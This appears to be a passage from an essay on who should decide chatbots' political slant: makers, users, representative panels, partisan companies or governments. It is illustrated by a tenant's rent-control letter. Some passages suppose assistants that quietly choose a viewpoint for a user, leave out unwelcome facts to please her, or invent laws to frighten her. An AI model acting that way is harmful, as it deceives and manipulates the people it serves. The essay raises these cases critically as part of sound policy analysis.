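On political subjects, emphasis belongs with the behaviour that needs safeguards, because the Princeton audit found that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's small political tilt. Gârbacea's bounds instead list emphasis among the things a system can adapt because they mainly affect the user.

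Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make a more cautious case in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They object to the "tyranny of the crowdworker", where a small group of paid raters, often fewer than 100, shapes a model for hundreds of millions of people. Personalisation could give more influence to people whose dialect, religion or politics a model's defaults serve badly.

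They also point out that the benefits and risks often have the same cause. A model that respects the tenant's values may reinforce her biases, and one that is very useful may make her dependent on it. For society, better representation of many viewpoints may come with deeper divisions. The people worst served by a model's defaults could also have the most work to do in correcting it.

Guessing a user's traits from her conversations makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely. Asking her to rate answers avoids some of that guessing, but it can narrow what she sees, because the system keeps giving her more of what she rated highly.

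Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control:

- The law forbids some content completely, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants.
- Each company then sets its own limits. One might allow a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only more centrist ones.
- The user decides everything that remains.

A lower level can't override a higher one. This prevents the worst abuses, but user choice doesn't replace the maker's politics. If a company considered strong support for rent control too partisan, the tenant could only choose among the milder positions it allowed. To get an assistant that strongly supported rent control, she would need a rival company with different limits.

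### Hall's menu of viewpoints

A company can find out a user's political preferences by guessing or by asking. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall calls the first approach "quiet personalisation". In the essay's example, a user asks what to think about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. The assistant infers from her history that she cares about trans inclusion and gives her the best argument against restrictions, without mentioning that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. She may not realise that it chose a perspective for her.

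Hall would instead have the assistant offer an explicit choice, such as between an analysis based on LGBTQ+ rights and one based on conservative social values. The user might pick the side the assistant would have guessed, but she would know she had picked it. Hall traces this ideal to the American free-speech tradition, in which citizens hear rival claims and judge for themselves.

To test the idea, Hall built a simple web app that gives a neutral answer first and then offers political personas. The essay sketches three ways to build this into a commercial chatbot. In the simplest, the assistant answers the question and then offers a deeper analysis from a stated viewpoint. This hardly slows the user down, but Hall doesn't know how many people would accept the offer. If few did, most would still see only the default answer.

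Another design shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. This makes the disagreement obvious, but it gives the user more to read, and somebody has to choose which viewpoints appear. On rent control, a tenants' advocate beside a free-market economist would make a different impression from two economists who disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* recommends showing several personas at once, because a single polished answer discourages people from comparing and questioning. It acknowledges that such designs still need testing with real users, and cites evidence that a chatbot can drift from its assigned persona within about eight turns.

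In the third design, the user chooses a persona from a marketplace before she starts. This makes the choice most explicit, but having to choose is a nuisance when most conversations have nothing to do with politics. She might also forget what she chose. If the tenant picked a progressive persona in January, she could mistake its October answer for a neutral one.

A company that writes the personas itself could easily caricature views its staff don't share. Hall suggests that political groups could write or approve them, anyone could submit one, or companies could base them on the published speeches of well-known politicians. Offering only a few personas would still be a political choice. The tenant might want both a cap on rents and fewer restrictions on building, a combination that could fit neither the progressive persona nor the conservative one.

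Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes its own models and assistant, and from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a large investment firm. The menu would make a chatbot less convenient and might reduce how much people use it, so it isn't an obvious favour to Meta. But it leaves companies in charge of what is on the menu, and it is easier for them to accept than a legal duty to be balanced. Hall also proposes that companies measure how both methods affect engagement and how much users learn. Those measurements would be a better basis for choosing than the essay's mock-ups.

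### A choice by a representative group

A sample of the public could choose the default if neither the company nor the individual should. Hall favours this for the neutral starting point, and would base it on how ordinary Americans from each party perceive the chatbot's answers. A company could then claim some public consent for its default, and would no longer be judging its own neutrality.

Anthropic tried a broader version in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting rules. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own rules, and the public put more weight on objectivity. The new model showed less social stereotyping on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's rules, but the two had similar political leanings.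 Changing who writes the rules may therefore have little effect on a political slant that comes from elsewhere in training.

OpenAI has compared its Spec with the public's preferences indirectly, by asking each participant to rank four possible answers to a prompt and having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Disagreements between the rankings could show where the Spec departs from what people want. But OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the result depends partly on which model does the ranking. The model it used had also learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

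The strongest objection to group choice is that a majority can be unfair or mistaken. Three raters were enough to produce a circle, and a national panel would contain many more disagreements. An American panel would also be setting defaults for people in India and Brazil. Supporters can answer that a panel could vote on procedures rather than on rent control itself. For example, it could vote on a rule that the assistant must help both sides equally well. It could also require support from every large group instead of a bare majority. In both companies' experiments, though, the company recruited the participants and decided what to do with their views.

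### Openly partisan models

Newspapers offer a precedent for a market of partisan chatbots. Hall cites research by economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that in 1870 almost 90% of US urban dailies that covered politics advertised their link to a party, so readers knew what they were buying. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, papers also began to compete on neutral facts. If most people prefer neutral answers, a free market in chatbots might move the same way.

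Under this approach, a tenant could ask a left-leaning model for the case for the cap and Gab's Arya for the case against it, and compare the two. No company would have to be neutral, and no official or executive would have to decide what counts as balanced.

Brookings objects that conservative alternatives will further polarise an already divided information system. Few people will consult both models, and those who use only one may come to treat its account as fact. A defender could reply that people already choose partisan news, and that an open slant is easier to correct for than a hidden one.

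A chatbot is much harder to build from scratch than a newspaper. Leading models cost so much that a small partisan company will usually adapt someone else's model or search engine, as Truth Social did for Truth Search. A market with dozens of labels could therefore still depend on a handful of underlying models, and users might get less variety than the number of labels suggests.

### The US order on "woke AI"

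A government can influence chatbots through what it buys or what it bans. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To be truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate when the answer is uncertain.

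Supporters of the order can say that an elected president has a better claim than a private company to decide what software the government uses. The best objection is that the order's idea of neutrality isn't neutral. Brookings points out that the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A model that treated these ideas as serious but disputed might satisfy most social scientists and still fail the order's test. The administration would answer that the order leaves the private market alone, so anyone outside government can still use a model that fails.

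The White House budget office published guidance for agencies in December 2025. Hall highlights an exception to the ban on partisan judgements, for those that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If a federal housing official asks a model for the strongest conservative case against rent control, the model can write it because the official's request prompted the judgement. The "readily accessible" wording seems to cover slants that a maker discloses, and the order lets companies comply by publishing system prompts, specifications or test results without handing over a model's weights.

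Hall reads the guidance as encouragement to infer what users want and give them matching political content, but the wording doesn't clearly support that. If a model slants its answer because of something in a user's chat history, the user hasn't asked for the slant and may not be able to see it. Hall's explicit menu fits the exception much better than this kind of personalisation does.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed adding the neutrality principle to its AI contracts. The effect on the models is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, which Hall links to pressure from policymakers and the public. But in Brookings' tests from about the same time, the mainstream chatbots other than Grok had not moved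 to the right. Vice President Vance's speech in December 2026 suggests the administration still isn't satisfied.

### Free speech and rules on slant

A law requiring every chatbot to be balanced would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld a balance rule for American broadcasters, the Fairness Doctrine, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. The rule lasted from 1949 to 1987, and many people believe it led stations to avoid controversial subjects. In 1974 the Court refused to allow a similar rule for newspapers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

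Chatbots don't use scarce frequencies, so the newspaper case seems the closer match. But courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as its maker's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI.

In practice, officials might use a rule on political slant against answers they dislike. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The users had asked for a ranking, and any ranking would have been an opinion. Even a company that could win in court may make its chatbot's answers blander to avoid the legal costs.

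Government purchasing raises fewer legal problems, since a buyer can choose what it wants. But a maker might find it easier to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies. In that case, the tenant's assistant would follow the government's standard even though no law required it to.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it doesn't require chatbots to be politically balanced. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's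 social or economic situation.

Suppose a landlord's chatbot invented an eviction law to frighten the tenant into giving up her flat. That would be deceptive, and losing her home would clearly be a significant harm. Inventing a study to change her vote on the cap would also be deceptive, but a court might not regard a changed vote as significant harm. An ordinary slant from training text would probably fall outside the ban.

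The Act also treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A campaign's persuasion bot could fall into that category, but a general assistant asked about an election probably wouldn't, so the extra duties don't cover most of the slant that researchers have measured. But this approach lets regulators judge a company's methods without deciding which political views are balanced, which weakens the free-speech objection.

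### The letter under each arrangement

The tenant asked for a letter supporting a 3% limit on rent increases. Here is what each arrangement would probably give her:

| Who decides | The letter |
|---|---|
| The maker, with a neutral default | The advocate's letter, as she asked, perhaps with a separate note to her about the effect on new building |
| The user, through a profile | The same letter, with details from earlier chats, such as her complaint about her landlord in March |
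| The user, through a menu | The advocate's letter, argued from the viewpoint she picks |
| A representative group | The advocate's letter, if the group's rule is to help every side equally |
| A partisan company | A fiercer letter from a tenants' union's model, or perhaps a request for more building from a conservative one |
| The government | The advocate's letter under the US order's standard, or the two-sided letter under a strict balance rule |

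Most rows contain the advocate's letter because an assistant can write what someone asks for without taking her side. A neutral assistant would write an equally good letter for her landlord. The softened letter appears in no row because none of these principles justifies weakening her demand without telling her.

Now suppose she only writes, "Help me write to the council about the rent cap." A neutral assistant would ask which side she is on, or draft an opening that leaves the question open. A quietly personalised one might begin, "As a tenant, I strongly support the cap," whether or not she does. A menu could offer her letters for the cap, against it or undecided. A tenants' union's model would draft a letter in support without asking her, but she would have chosen it knowing its politics.

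### A question of fact

Before she sends the letter, the tenant asks, "Rent control has never reduced the number of homes for rent, has it?" She hopes it hasn't, but it has in at least one well-studied case. The economist Rebecca Diamond and her colleagues at Stanford studied San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control and found that owners of the newly covered buildings cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%, for example by selling flats to people who would live in them. Tenants in those buildings were also more likely to stay in their homes.

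A good answer would be: "Yes, it has. In San Francisco, owners covered by a 1994 law cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%, though their tenants were more likely to stay in their homes. The effect of your city's cap would depend on its details." This answer corrects her mistake without telling her to oppose the cap.

A neutral assistant would get this right only if its maker separates facts from values, as Hall recommends. If the assistant treated every political subject as a matter of opinion, it might reply that some people think rent control reduces supply and others disagree, without telling her that the claim in her question is false.

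Following the user does the most damage here. An assistant that knows she supports the cap could say that the evidence is complicated and then describe only the tenants who stayed. Under Gârbacea's bounds it could not deny the 15%, but it could still mislead her if it were allowed to personalise emphasis. A menu of personas carries the same risk. A progressive persona could reasonably put the tenants' security first, as long as it also gave her the supply figure.

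A representative group couldn't settle the question about San Francisco by voting, since a majority can be wrong. It could require assistants to correct false claims, whichever side the claims favour. A partisan model might leave out the figure, and the tenant would then find it only if she also asked a rival model.

Under the US order's truth-seeking principle, a model used in a federal housing office would have to give the accurate answer. But the government would also judge whether the supplier had complied, and it may have its own rent policy to defend.
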